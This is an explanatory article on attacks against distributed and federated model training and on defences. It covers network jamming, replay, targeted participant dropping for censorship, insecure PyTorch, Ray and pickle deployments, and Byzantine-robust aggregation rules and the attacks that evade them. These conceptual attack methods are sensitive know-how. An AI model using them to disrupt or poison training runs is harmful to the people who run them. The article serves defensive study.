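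However, the result then depends on which updates arrive in time. This makes it harder for engineers to repeat a computation exactly, which they must do to find silent corruption. Google's system logs the order of events so that they can replay them.

Training can also survive the loss of a whole site. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes a DiLoCo run on three supercomputers. The system assigned blocks of training data to each site. Sites left the run four times. The system took back 1.2% of the blocks, and no block was lost or used twice.

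The resulting model was much worse than one trained centrally, with a perplexity of 34.7 against 28.2. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the loss was about 0.21 higher. The comparison does not separate the effect of the departures from that of DiLoCo's infrequent exchanges, and the experiment used only one small model.

### How many participants can be missing?

Avraham and colleagues tested this with a 1-billion-parameter model in a four-stage pipeline, with 16 machines per stage. Each machine trained its own copy of its stage. Every 20 steps, the machines in a stage averaged 5% of their parameters, so averaging all the parameters took 400 steps. A machine that missed a round kept its own values for that 5% until the next cycle, and the copies drifted apart.

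The team then made some machines hang until they timed out and others quit in the middle of a transfer. Machines joining the run failed in one round out of five at first, and later in every round. Training slowed markedly when fewer than about 85% of the expected participants completed the averaging, or, in a stage of 16, when more than two were missing on average. Progress nearly stalled between steps 9,000 and 12,000, with the loss around 3.1. The last faulty machines were gone by about step 14,000, and the loss then fell from 3.04 to 2.97 by the end of the run. The 85% figure comes from one run in which several kinds of failure overlapped, so the threshold could well differ for another model or averaging schedule.

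Differences in speed did less harm. In another test, the fastest machines on a stage processed about ten times as much data as the slowest, but the loss generally stayed close to that of a run with equal machines. Then 36 machines with network delays of 80 milliseconds joined. Averaging took so long that seven of them dropped out, and the model improved more slowly until the delays subsided.

Because of these tests, Pluralis set up its public Pluralis-8B run so that a machine shuts itself down if it fails two of three consecutive averaging rounds. This rule works against accidental failures, but it runs on the contributor's own machine, so a contributor who wanted to disrupt training could try to disable it.

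## What can an attacker do through the network and the cluster software?

Accidental faults occur more or less at random, but an attacker can choose which link to cut and when. An outsider, who takes no part in the training, might control a router, park near a hospital with a radio transmitter, or find a cluster open to the internet without a password.

### Reading, changing and resending messages

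If messages travel unencrypted, anyone on the route can read them. In federated learning the server sends out the whole model in every round, so an eavesdropper gets the model as well as the updates, which can reveal private training data. In *Chained Attacks on Drone-Based Federated Learning*, Sabo, Alkharsh and colleagues (2026) recorded unencrypted traffic with ordinary network tools and recovered some of the model's weights from it.

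An attacker who can also change messages has the powers of a dishonest participant without having to join. Changing a single bit can ruin a training step. Computers often store gradient entries as 32-bit floating-point numbers, and flipping the highest exponent bit of 0.01 turns it into about 3.4 × 10³⁶. Averaging that with 15 honest values still leaves about 2 × 10³⁵. A server can easily reject a number that large, but subtler changes are harder to notice.

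An attacker can replay a message without reading it. If the server accepts a second copy of a genuine update, it counts one participant twice, and the copy is based on an older version of the model. Dang and colleagues associate this risk with asynchronous training, in which the server applies each update as it arrives. Late updates are normal in this kind of training, so an old one looks less suspicious.

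### Delaying and blocking messages

Encryption does not stop an attacker from blocking messages, for example by jamming a radio link. In synchronous training, the server waits for every participant, so a round takes as long as its slowest one. *FLINT* (Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain, 2026) tested this on a small 5G network with three participants. With one participant jammed, a round took 243 seconds on average instead of 44. The whole run took 152% longer, which implies that the jamming affected about a third of the rounds. The final accuracy hardly changed.

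With asynchronous training, jamming made the model worse but did not delay the other participants. In one test, the loss kept rising for about 15 updates after the jamming ended, then recovered almost completely.

A synchronous server can avoid long waits by continuing without late participants, as many systems do after accidental failures. But this lets an attacker influence whose data the model learns from, which matters most when participants hold different kinds of data. Sabo and colleagues trained an image classifier for ten rounds on two sets of small computers standing in for drones. From round 5, they forced a growing share of the computers off the Wi-Fi network, reaching eight of the ten Raspberry Pis by round 8.

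| Participants | Data | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Raspberry Pis | Similar | 57.0% | 49.8% |
| 10 Raspberry Pis | Heterogeneous | 55.4% | 39.6% |
| 7 Jetsons (faster) | Similar | 73.4% | 71.1% |
| 7 Jetsons (faster) | Heterogeneous | 76.3% | 68.4% |

The runs ended soon after the attack, so longer training might have closed some of the gap. The attack also relied on a Wi-Fi network with unprotected control messages. Protection exists, but some common small devices do not fully support it.

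In peer-to-peer training, a participant that loses its links can learn only from its own data. In the simulations of *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025), vehicles averaged 80% accuracy when they could exchange updates and 68% when an attacker had cut every link. The lowest accuracy of any vehicle fell from 70% to 47%. Jamming the best-performing vehicles did more harm than jamming vehicles at random.

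### Dropping chosen participants

A careful attacker can make a model fail on one class of examples, such as texts about companies, and leave the rest of its performance almost intact. Severi, Jagielski and colleagues (2022) studied this kind of attack in *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning*. They suggest that a government could use it to censor a word-prediction model, especially in a minority language, if its speakers live in one region and share a network.

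The attacker first has to find out which participants hold examples of the target class. Encryption hides the individual updates, but the attacker can still see who takes part in each round. Severi and colleagues also assume that the attacker obtains every new version of the shared model, which is possible by joining the run as an ordinary participant. The attacker needs some examples of the target class too, and uses them to measure how much each round improved the model:

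Lₜ = loss before round t − loss after round t

The attacker gives every participant in round t the score Lₜ, then averages each participant's scores over many rounds. If the loss falls by 0.3 in one round and rises by 0.1 in another, a participant in both rounds has an average score of 0.1. Participants with high averages probably hold examples of the target class, and the attacker blocks their updates from then on.

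In one experiment, 60 participants trained a model to sort texts into 14 categories, with 10 taking part in each round. Fifteen held examples of the target category, and after 30 rounds the method had correctly identified an average of 10 of them. Blocking five participants chosen this way reduced accuracy on the target category from 53% to 6% by the end of training, while blocking five at random left it at 54%. Across the experiments with encrypted traffic, the targeted attack lowered overall accuracy by only about 1% on average, so an operator who watched only the overall score could easily miss the attack.

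The attacker does not need to see the whole network. In an image test, an attacker who could observe only 20 of the 60 participants still cut accuracy on the target class by about 44% of its original value.

The server can use the same scoring method to find the most helpful participants and select them more often. In another text experiment, the attack reduced accuracy on the target category from 87% to 17%, but with this defence accuracy reached 96%. However, the server must know which category to protect and have its own examples of it.

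### What encrypted traffic reveals

Encryption hides what a message contains but usually not its size or timing. An uncompressed update takes about 4 bytes per parameter, so its size reveals the size of the model. The time between messages shows how long a participant spends computing, which depends on the type of model.

*FLARE* (Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) used such clues from encrypted Wi-Fi traffic to distinguish convolutional networks, which often process images, from recurrent networks, which process sequences. Its F1 score, which falls with both false alarms and misses, was at least 0.98 out of 1 when the tests covered only types of model it had been trained on, and about 0.9 when they included unfamiliar ones.

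Knowing the model's type helps an attacker choose how much bandwidth to take away. When the researchers cut two-thirds of the bandwidth that one participant needed to train a convolutional network, synchronous training took 109% longer to reach its target accuracy. When they mistook the network for a recurrent one and planned the attack for that type, training took only 0.1% longer.

In 5G networks, outsiders cannot see individual data packets, but the base station broadcasts an unencrypted schedule of which device may send how much, and when. In *FLINT*, Shuvo and colleagues recorded this schedule with a radio receiver. About five minutes of it was enough to distinguish three families of models with an F1 score of 0.93. But the method wrongly assigned 89% of unfamiliar traffic to one of those families, so an attacker would already need to know that a device was training one of them. Padding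 every update to a fixed size increased traffic by 14% to 89%, and the method still identified 80% of the samples.

Traffic inside data centres follows regular patterns too. According to *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025), engineers who know a model's architecture and how the work is split can calculate exactly how much data each pair of GPUs will exchange. An attacker who could measure the traffic might be able to estimate a secret model's architecture, though this would not reveal its parameters or training data.

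### Why training software trusts the network

Many researchers and companies use PyTorch to train models. According to PyTorch's *Security Policy*, its distributed features are for internal communication only. "For performance reasons", they send messages between machines unencrypted and do not check who is connecting. Anyone who can reach the network can run any program on the machines, with the same privileges as the person running PyTorch.

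Encrypting traffic inside a data centre can take a lot of processor time. A 400-gigabit port moves 50 gigabytes per second. If one processor core can encrypt 4 gigabytes per second, a plausible figure for a modern chip, each port would keep about a dozen cores busy unless the network card did the work. On a 60-megabit home connection, encryption would take about 0.2% of one core. Participants on slow public links, who badly need encryption, can therefore use it with almost no extra load. The owner of a fast private network, where the load is heaviest, may not need it.

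PyTorch's developers do not consider this lack of protection a vulnerability. Corgea's *Withdrawn Advisory* reproduces a warning that rated the problem in one of PyTorch's distributed features 9.8 out of 10 for severity. The warning's publishers later withdrew it because it described known functionality. Software built on PyTorch can inherit the risk. vLLM, a program that runs finished language models, uses PyTorch for some communication between machines, so its *Security Guide* repeats PyTorch's warnings.

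The danger often comes from deserialisation, the step that turns received bytes back into objects a program can use. Python's standard format for this, pickle, can include instructions that the receiving computer carries out as it loads the object. An attacker can therefore run code on a computer that loads a pickled message they sent. Formats that carry only data are safer because they don't include such instructions.

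Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* traces how this mistake spread through software for running finished models. Developers had copied code between projects, including the part that used pickle to load messages from unauthenticated connections. Meta fixed its version in October 2024, vLLM and NVIDIA in May 2025, and Modular in June. When Oligo published its findings, SGLang, another widely used project, had only partial fixes, and a Microsoft research project was still vulnerable. Oligo also found thousands of exposed connections of the type these programs use, though it did not show that all were vulnerable.

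### Attacks on exposed clusters

Attackers have already taken over machine-learning clusters on a large scale. Many of the known cases involve Ray, an open-source framework for running programs across many machines. Anyone who can reach Ray's job interface can run programs through it without a password. Ray's maintainers regard this as intended behaviour because they designed Ray for a "strictly-controlled network environment". They have never directly fixed it, although public databases list it as a vulnerability.

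In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) describe two campaigns that exploited it. Their company, Oligo Security, saw the first attacks in late 2023 and made them public in March 2024. By then, attackers had compromised thousands of servers and used them to mine cryptocurrency and steal passwords and data. Different attackers began a second campaign, possibly in September 2024, and it was still active in November 2025. They used Ray's scheduling features to spread to every machine in a cluster. They also limited their programs to about 60% of the processors, which made them harder to notice.

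The number of Ray servers exposed to the internet grew from a few thousand at the time of the first disclosure to more than 230,000. Some of these were decoys that researchers had set up to attract attackers, and Lumelsky and Elbaz confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or compromised. Oligo also has a commercial interest, since it sells protection against such attacks. The attackers mainly wanted computing power, but the same access could let someone copy a model or interfere with its training.

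Keeping Ray off the public internet does not always protect it. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) describes a second flaw, which Ray's maintainers did fix. If a developer visited a malicious web page, the page could send commands to Ray through the developer's browser, which was inside the private network. The flaw became public in November 2025. In August 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA reported that attackers were exploiting it and gave federal agencies three days to install the fix.

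The same month, Arghire (2026), in *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*, reported attacks on MLflow, a program for tracking machine-learning experiments. Attackers could steal credentials by making an MLflow server send requests to other machines on its internal network. A supporting program that doesn't handle gradients can therefore give an attacker access to the cloud accounts behind a training run.

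### Dependence on a single provider

Even a training run with participants all over the world may depend on one company. The participants in *Covenant-72B* each uploaded their updates to storage at Cloudflare, a large internet company, instead of connecting to one another directly. A validator then chose which updates to use, and everyone downloaded those from Cloudflare.

With shared storage, participants don't need to accept incoming connections, which home and office networks often block. They can also upload at different times, and the validator can check an update before anyone uses it. But although the participants did not have to trust one another, they still had to rely on shared services. If Cloudflare had gone down or suspended their accounts, no one could have exchanged updates. The run also depended on the validator and on Bittensor, the blockchain that coordinated the participants.

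Attackers can also break into providers. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, list Lightning AI, which provides software and computing for AI development, among several companies breached in the weeks before November 30, 2026. They do not say what the attackers took. In general, an attacker inside a storage provider could delete updates, or replace them if participants could not check where they came from.

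### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence is to isolate the cluster on a private network that outsiders cannot reach. This adds little or no delay to training, and both PyTorch and Ray rely on it. However, administrators have to block every route into the network, including through developers' laptops and supporting programs like MLflow. Participants who can connect only over the public internet need other protection.

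Machines can use mutual authentication, in which both sides of a connection prove who they are with cryptographic keys, usually together with encryption. The standard method, TLS, also detects changed or replayed messages within a connection. Someone has to issue a key to each machine and cancel it if the machine is lost or stolen. Many systems leave part of this work to outside companies that vouch for keys, so their security also depends on those companies. Nanos and colleagues list bogus TLS keys at one such company, eMudhra, among recent incidents. All-reduce needs this protection too because, as Dang and colleagues note, a group without a central server still has to check who belongs to it.

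When messages pass through a storage provider, TLS protects them only on the way to and from the provider. A participant can protect an update along the whole route by signing it with its own key. The signature should also cover the round number, so that nobody can reuse the update in a later round. A common type of signature adds only 64 bytes to a 2-gigabyte update like those in *Covenant-72B*. Signatures work less well with all-reduce, because nobody receives the complete updates that the participants signed.

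Developers can also sign software so that machines refuse versions altered after release. Signing would not have prevented the *ShadowMQ* flaws, which were in the official versions.

A server can defend against floods of messages by limiting how many it accepts from each sender. A limit that is too strict will also shut out honest participants who reconnect often because their links are poor, and no limit on the server can stop radio jamming. A second route, such as a cable beside a wireless link or a second storage provider, can help if it does not share the first route's weakness. But it costs extra, and participants who send every update by both routes double their uploads.

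All these checks show only that a message came from someone who holds the right key. Sabo and colleagues tested an attack using a key copied from a drone, for example one that had crashed. Their server used TLS and required each participant to sign a timestamp with its key. The researchers forced the real device offline and connected with the copied credentials, and the server accepted the impostor. Special hardware can make keys harder to copy, but drone makers rarely use it because of its demands on battery and processing power. Even if nobody can copy a key, its rightful owner can still sign a false update, and the signature will be valid.

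## How can one dishonest participant spoil an average, and how do robust rules stop it?

A valid signature on an update proves who sent it, but if the server averages the updates, a single dishonest participant can still make the result any value it chooses.

### Participants that may send anything

Computer scientists took the word "Byzantine" from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease. The paper describes generals besieging a city who must agree by messenger whether to attack. Some of them are traitors, who may tell one colleague to attack and another to retreat. A crashed computer stops sending messages, but a Byzantine one may send wrong values, or different values to different recipients.

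The usual protection is replication, in which several machines do the same calculation and the majority answer counts. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) point out that this would defeat the purpose of distributed training, because every participant would have to process the same data. When participants process different data, even honest gradients differ, so there is no single right answer to vote for.

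Their model has a reliable server and n participants, of whom up to f are Byzantine, and the server does not know which. The Byzantine participants know the aggregation rule, see every honest update before they send their own, and can plan together. Few real attackers know that much, but a defence that holds against such an attacker also holds against weaker ones and against accidents. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), the conference version of the paper, lists software bugs and biased local data among the possible causes of Byzantine behaviour.

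### How to choose the average

Suppose five participants each send a gradient for a single parameter. The four honest ones send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, which average 1.075. The fifth wants the server to end up with −5, so it solves for its own message x:

(0.9 + 1.0 + 1.1 + 1.3 + x) / 5 = −5

x = −25 − 4.3 = −29.3

At a learning rate of 0.1, the server should have lowered the parameter by about 0.11. Instead it raises it by 0.5.

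The same calculation works for any target. To make the average equal U, the attacker sends

x = n · U − (sum of the honest updates)

and it can do this for every parameter at once. Blanchard and colleagues prove the result for weighted averages too. Giving a suspicious participant a small weight does not help, because it can send proportionally larger numbers. The attacker doesn't need exact knowledge either. If it guesses that the others will each send about 1, it sends −29, and the average comes out at −4.94.

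### Rules that limit outliers

The server can instead take the **median** of each parameter, by sorting the values and keeping the middle one. The sorted list is −29.3, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, so the median is 1.0. It would still be 1.0 if the attacker sent −29 million, because making the lowest value lower doesn't change the middle one.

The **trimmed mean** drops the f smallest and f largest values for each parameter and averages the n − 2f that remain. With f = 1, the server drops −29.3 and 1.3:

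(0.9 + 1.0 + 1.1) / 3 = 1.0

An honest value goes out along with the false one.

The median and the trimmed mean treat each parameter separately, so they can return a combination that nobody sent. *Introduction to Robust Machine-Learning* (Pinot and Gupta, 2023) gives an example with two parameters and five updates: (3, 6), (1, 2), (3, 4), (6, 3) and (8, 1). The median is (3, 3) and the trimmed mean is (4, 3).

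**Krum**, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates. Two attackers working together can defeat a simpler rule, which chooses the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Suppose a sixth participant joins the example and sends −5. The other attacker's −29.3 pulls the average of all six values down to exactly −5. The average is always the point with the smallest total squared distance to the values, so the server picks −5.

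Krum avoids this by counting only near neighbours. Each update gets the score

score(i) = sum of ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² over the n − f − 2 updates xⱼ nearest to xᵢ

where ‖ ‖ stands for the length of a list of numbers treated as an arrow. The server keeps the update with the lowest score. With n = 5 and f = 1, each update has two neighbours that count.

| Update | Two nearest neighbours | Score |
|---|---|---|
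| 0.9 | 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 and 0.9 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
| 1.3 | 1.1 and 1.0 | 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13 |
| −29.3 | 0.9 and 1.0 | 912.04 + 918.09 = 1,830.13 |

Krum also returns 1.0, but it discards every other participant's update. A variant called MultiKrum averages the m updates with the lowest scores. With m = 4, it returns 1.075, which is exactly the average of the honest updates.

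The **geometric median** is the point y that minimises the total distance to all the updates, without squaring:

‖y − x₁‖ + ‖y − x₂‖ + … + ‖y − xₙ‖

The geometric median minimizes the sum of the distances to the updates, so each update pulls on it equally hard from any distance. Minimizing the squared distances instead would give the ordinary average, on which an update pulls harder the further away it is. For a single parameter, the geometric median is the same as the median, which is again 1.0 in this example. For updates with several parameters there is no direct formula, so the server has to approximate the geometric median in repeated passes.

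For the trimmed mean and Krum, the operator has to estimate the number of dishonest participants, f, in advance. If two of six participants send −29.3 and the server trims only one value from each end, one false value remains and the result is about −6.6. The median doesn't require this estimate and returns 0.95.

Rules that treat each parameter separately also work poorly with heavy compression. Suppose 20 participants compress their updates as in the Covenant run, where each sent 64 of every 4,096 entries. Each entry then receives 20 × 64 / 4,096 ≈ 0.3 values on average. If the server counts missing entries as zero, the median is zero almost everywhere and the model hardly changes. An operator therefore cannot simply replace the average with a median in such a system, but researchers have designed robust methods for compressed gradients, according to *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine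 Robustness* (2026).

### Why half is the limit

When two of four participants send 0 and the other two send 1, the right answer is 0 if the first pair is honest and 1 if the second pair is. The server receives the same four numbers in both cases, so any rule that depends only on those numbers must be wrong in one of them. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) uses this argument to prove that robust aggregation requires n > 2f, meaning that fewer than half of the participants are Byzantine.

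To go beyond this limit, the server needs something else it can trust. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) describes methods that score each update against clean data held by the server. The validator in the Covenant run worked in a similar way, testing whether an update lowered the loss on samples of text. Such a server could in principle recognise a few honest updates among many false ones. But Ruan and colleagues note that clean data is often unavailable. A hospital consortium with a good shared sample of patients would also have less reason to use federated learning. If the server has access to the participants' data, it can also recompute some of their work.

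### How close to the honest average?

Of the five rules above, only MultiKrum returned the honest average of 1.075, while the other four returned 1.0. No rule can always hit the honest average, because the server does not know who is honest. Allouah and colleagues therefore ask for a result that is close to it compared with how much the honest updates differ among themselves. Write x̄ for the honest average and F for the rule's output. A rule is robust if there is a constant κ such that, whatever the Byzantine participants send,

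‖F − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (average of ‖xᵢ − x̄‖² over the honest participants)

The quantity in brackets is the spread of the honest updates. If all the honest participants send the same update, the spread is zero, and the rule must return exactly that update.

In the example, the spread is 0.0219 and the squared error is 0.075² = 0.0056, about 0.26 times the spread. But κ has to cover the worst message an attacker could send, and −29.3 is far from the worst. Against Krum, the attacker does more damage by copying the lowest honest value, 0.9. The two updates of 0.9 then have the lowest score, so Krum returns 0.9 and the squared error is 1.4 times the spread.

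Allouah and colleagues show that no rule can have a κ below f / (n − 2f). Suppose that four of five participants send 0 and one sends 1. If the four are the honest ones, their spread is zero, so the rule must return 0. If one of the zeros is false instead, the rule receives the same inputs and still returns 0, but the honest average is 0.25. The squared error is then 0.0625 and the spread is 0.1875, so κ must be at least 1/3. With 49 Byzantine participants among 100, the minimum κ is 24.5, which makes the guarantee almost worthless even before the attackers reach half.

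The table compares the rules for n participants and d parameters. The last column applies the proven formulas to 100 participants, 10 of them Byzantine. The lowest possible κ in this case is 0.125.

| Rule | Calculations per round, roughly | Byzantine participants tolerated | κ is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | n · d | Fewer than half | 5.1 |
| Trimmed mean | n · d, or somewhat more with full sorting | Fewer than half | 0.84 |
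| Geometric median | n · d per pass | Fewer than half | 5.1 |
| Krum | n² · d | Fewer than half | 6.6 |
| MultiKrum, averaging 90 updates | n² · d | Fewer than half | 2.6 |

Krum takes a lot of computation because it compares every pair of updates. Twenty participants make 190 pairs, but a thousand make about 500,000. The original version also needs n > 2f + 2, where n is the number of participants and f is the number who are dishonest. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) raised the dishonest share Krum can tolerate to just under half by counting one more neighbour for each update.

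The trimmed mean can stay closer to the honest average than the median does, so its advantage is not just a matter of better proofs. Suppose 45 honest participants send −1 and 45 send +1, so that the honest average is 0. If ten Byzantine participants also send +1, the median, Krum and the geometric median all give 1, while the trimmed mean gives 0.125.

The figures for Krum and MultiKrum come from Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. Practitioners had long preferred MultiKrum because it did better in experiments, but Blanchard and colleagues had left open how to prove that choosing the m best updates at once is safe. Bareilles and colleagues describe their proof as the first, although the 2022 paper on averaging momentums had already used a different method to bound the error of a nearly identical rule. For 10 attackers among 100, they put Krum's κ between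 1.2 and 6.6 and MultiKrum's between 0.5 and 2.6, so their results do not yet settle how much better MultiKrum is.

### Why training stops short

A robust rule guarantees a nearly correct step, and many nearly correct steps bring the model close to a good solution, but not all the way. Allouah and colleagues prove that if every honest participant computes its gradient on all its data, then after T steps training has found a model for which

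‖gradient of the honest loss‖² ≤ 4κG² + C / T

G² is an upper limit on the spread of the honest gradients, and C depends on the starting point and the shape of the loss. The second term approaches zero as the number of steps grows, but the first remains. If G is 0.1 and 10 of 100 participants are Byzantine, the bound allows training to stall while the true gradient still has a length of 0.18 with the trimmed mean, or 0.45 with the median.

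This floor exists because the true gradient shrinks as the model improves, while the differences between participants do not. Late in training, the honest values in the running example might all be 1.05 lower, at −0.15, −0.05, 0.05 and 0.25. Their average is 0.025, so the parameter should go down slightly. If the attacker sends −29.3, the median, the trimmed mean and Krum all return −0.05, and the parameter goes up. The error is still 0.075, but it is now large enough to reverse the step.

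Honest gradients differ because participants may hold different kinds of data and because each computes its gradient on a random batch. The noise from random batches, with variance σ², adds a floor proportional to κσ². Larger batches reduce it, but cutting the variance to a quarter takes a batch four times as large and four times the computing. Ruan and colleagues proved matching lower limits in 2026, so a better analysis of these methods cannot remove either floor. Using momentum removes the noise floor but not the floor due to differences in participants' data.

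The guarantee is especially weak for updates that combine many local steps. The honest pseudo-gradients in Google's Decoupled DiLoCo were almost at right angles to one another. If 12 honest participants send such updates, each of length 1, their average has length 0.29 and their spread is 0.92. With four attackers among 16 participants, κ is at least 4 / 8 = 0.5. Even this minimum allows an error of length 0.68, more than twice the length of the honest average. A rule may do better in practice, but the definition alone does not guarantee a step in the right direction.

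### Attacks that build up over time

An attacker can exploit the noise in honest updates by sending updates that look ordinary in any single round but are always biased slightly in the same direction. Over thousands of rounds, these small errors add up, while the honest noise cancels out.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, prove that this weakness affects every method that ignores who sent what in earlier rounds. For any such method, some training problems leave an error proportional to (f / n) · σ², however long training lasts. These methods include the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and Krum if participants send plain gradients.

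The remedy is for each participant to average its own gradients over time before sending anything. Participant i keeps a running average mᵢ and sends that instead of its latest gradient gᵢ:

mᵢ ← β · mᵢ + (1 − β) · gᵢ

The server then applies a robust rule to m₁, …, mₙ. DiLoCo, by contrast, applies momentum to the shared model after aggregation, which is too late to help the rule separate honest updates from false ones.

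With β = 0.99, each message averages roughly the last 100 gradients. If the noise is independent from round to round, its variance falls to (1 − β) / (1 + β), or about 0.5%, of its original value, and its standard deviation to about 7%. An attacker's constant shift of 0.2 standard deviations, which nobody would notice among plain gradients, therefore amounts to 2.8 standard deviations among the running averages. The attacker must either stand out or use a much smaller shift. However, old gradients belong to earlier versions of the model, so a very long memory makes the updates stale.

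Karimireddy and colleagues tested this with 25 participants training an image classifier. Five of them were Byzantine in most tests, and 11 were in one test. Momentum generally improved every rule, most clearly against the two attacks designed to hide in the noise.

*Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) extends this approach to Muon, a newer alternative to Adam. Experiments on language models are still small by industrial standards. For example, *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026) uses a single workstation to test another defence on a 1.2-billion-parameter model that sorts news articles by topic.

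Even a successful defence slows training. In Karimireddy and colleagues' analysis, the number of steps needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to 1/n + f/n when training is long, ignoring constants, where n is the number of participants and f is the number of attackers. With 100 participants, the sum is 0.01 if there are no attackers and 0.11 if there are 10, so training could need about eleven times as many steps. Doubling both groups reduces the sum only to 0.105.

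Momentum also requires stable identities. A phone that joins for only one round has no earlier gradients to average. If different participants can be Byzantine in every round, the lower limit on the error applies to all methods, including those with memory. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance, which also makes Sybil attacks harder. Registration suits a group of hospitals better than a training run that anyone can join.

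### Limiting each participant's pull

Medians and Krum can fail even without an attack, because they discard honest updates that are unusual. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a model to recognise ten handwritten digits, using data in which half the examples showed one digit, a quarter showed another, and so on. Sixteen participants drew from the same mixture, each using one example at a time. Most gradients in any round came from the two most common digits, so the median, the geometric median and Krum treated the rest as outliers. The model learned only those two digits and reached 75% accuracy.

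Their alternative, centred clipping, keeps every update but limits how far each can pull the result. The server starts from a reference point v, normally the result of the previous round, and computes

v ← v + (1/n) · sum over i of (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ / ‖xᵢ − v‖)

The server uses any update within distance τ of v unchanged. If an update is farther away, the server shortens its difference from v to length τ and keeps the direction the same.

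With v = 1.0 and τ = 0.3 in the running example, the honest values differ from v by −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.3, so none needs shortening. The attacker's difference of −30.3 is shortened to −0.3. The five differences then add up to zero, so the result is again 1.0. Whatever the attacker sends, it can move the result by at most τ / n = 0.06 in either direction.

Centred clipping needs only about n · d calculations per pass, and one pass was usually enough. It matched or beat the other rules in almost all the experiments, and models trained with it also learned the rare digits. But clipping does not stop a small, constant push, so it still needs momentum, which also makes honest updates more alike and so lets the server use a smaller τ.

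The proof covers only runs in which at most 10% of participants are Byzantine, and its constants are far too large to be useful in practice. The experiments had 5 or 11 attackers among 25 participants, well above that limit.

### When there is no server

In peer-to-peer training, each participant has to apply a robust rule itself when it combines its neighbours' models with its own. A trimmed mean or a median protects it from extreme values only if attackers supply fewer than half of the models it combines. A participant with four neighbours combines five models, including its own, so three attackers among those neighbours form a majority. This can happen even in a network of thousands if attackers can choose where to connect.

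A peer has one advantage over a server in that it can trust its own model. Allouah and colleagues mention a method that uses the peer's own model as a reference point. One way to do this is for each participant to average the n − f models closest to its own, including its own. If the five numbers in the running example are the participants' values for one parameter, the participant with 1.3 drops −29.3 and averages 1.3, 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9 to get 1.075. The other honest participants get the same result, so they all agree after one exchange.

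But a Byzantine peer can send different values to different neighbours, like the traitor among the generals. Suppose it sends 1.6 to the participant with 1.3, and 0.6 to the participant with 0.9. Each false value is close enough to replace an honest one:

(1.3 + 1.1 + 1.0 + 1.6) / 4 = 1.25

(0.9 + 1.0 + 1.1 + 0.6) / 4 = 0.9

The two participants started 0.4 apart and are still 0.35 apart. The attacker can keep the honest models from coming together by repeating this every round.

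Participants can prevent this by comparing short cryptographic fingerprints of the models they received, which avoids sending whole models again. Without signatures, a group can reliably agree on what each member sent only if fewer than a third of its members are Byzantine. Signatures remove that limit, because nobody can alter a signed message while passing it on. Both methods take extra rounds of messages. Participants still need a robust rule afterwards, because a Byzantine peer can send the same false model to everyone.

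An ordinary ring all-reduce can't compute a median, because the machines pass on partial sums rather than individual updates. Participants can instead split their updates into n pieces, one for each participant to combine. Each participant collects its assigned piece from everyone, takes the median or trimmed mean, and sends the result back. This creates about as much traffic as an ordinary all-reduce. But a Byzantine participant can return any numbers for its assigned part of the model, unless others repeat its calculation.

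## When do robust aggregation rules fail?

Robust rules discard or shrink updates that lie far from the rest. An attacker can get past them by sending updates that are close to the honest ones but push the model in the same harmful direction every round. The rules can also fail without an attacker, because they can discard or shrink updates from an honest participant whose data is unusual.

### Attacks that stay inside the honest spread

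Suppose 80 honest participants and 20 attackers send values for one parameter. The honest values follow a bell curve around the right answer with a standard deviation of 1, and every attacker sends a value 1 below the right answer. About 13 honest values are even lower, so a filter strict enough to remove the attackers' values would also remove those 13. The attackers lower the average by 0.20, the median by 0.32, and the trimmed mean, which drops the 20 lowest and 20 highest values, by 0.31.

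The average does best because a small falsification shifts it only slightly. The median depends only on how many values lie on each side of it, so −1 shifts it as much as −1,000,000 would.

A shift of 0.32 does little harm in one round, but the attackers push in the same direction every time, so over 10,000 rounds their shifts add up to 3,200. Noise in the honest updates typically moves the median by about 0.14 per round, but in random directions, so over the same period it adds up to only about 14.

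*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) calculates how far from the average attackers can place their values and still control the median. They need enough honest values farther out than their own to form a majority together. With 24 attackers among 50 participants, they need two. The paper sets the distance at 1.75 standard deviations, which 2 in 50 values on a bell curve exceed. But those two values can come only from the 26 honest participants, so about 1.43 would be safer for the attackers. They can estimate the average and standard deviation from their own data, without seeing anyone else's updates.

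In the experiments, 51 participants trained a small image classifier that reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. When about a fifth of them sent values one standard deviation off in every parameter, accuracy fell by 28% of its original value with plain averaging, 45% with the trimmed mean and 66% with Krum. It fell by 52% with Bulyan, which uses Krum repeatedly to select n − 2f updates and then takes a kind of trimmed mean of them. Krum did worst because it uses a single update unchanged, and it often selected the attackers' update.

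Plain averaging is still no solution. Baruch and colleagues suggest that a group of attackers could have one member send a huge number, which would control the average if the server had no defence.

*Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) exploits the fact that when the true gradient is short, an estimate can be close to it and still point in the opposite direction. A small step against the estimate reduces the loss only if the estimate's inner product with the true gradient is positive, meaning that the angle between them is less than 90 degrees.

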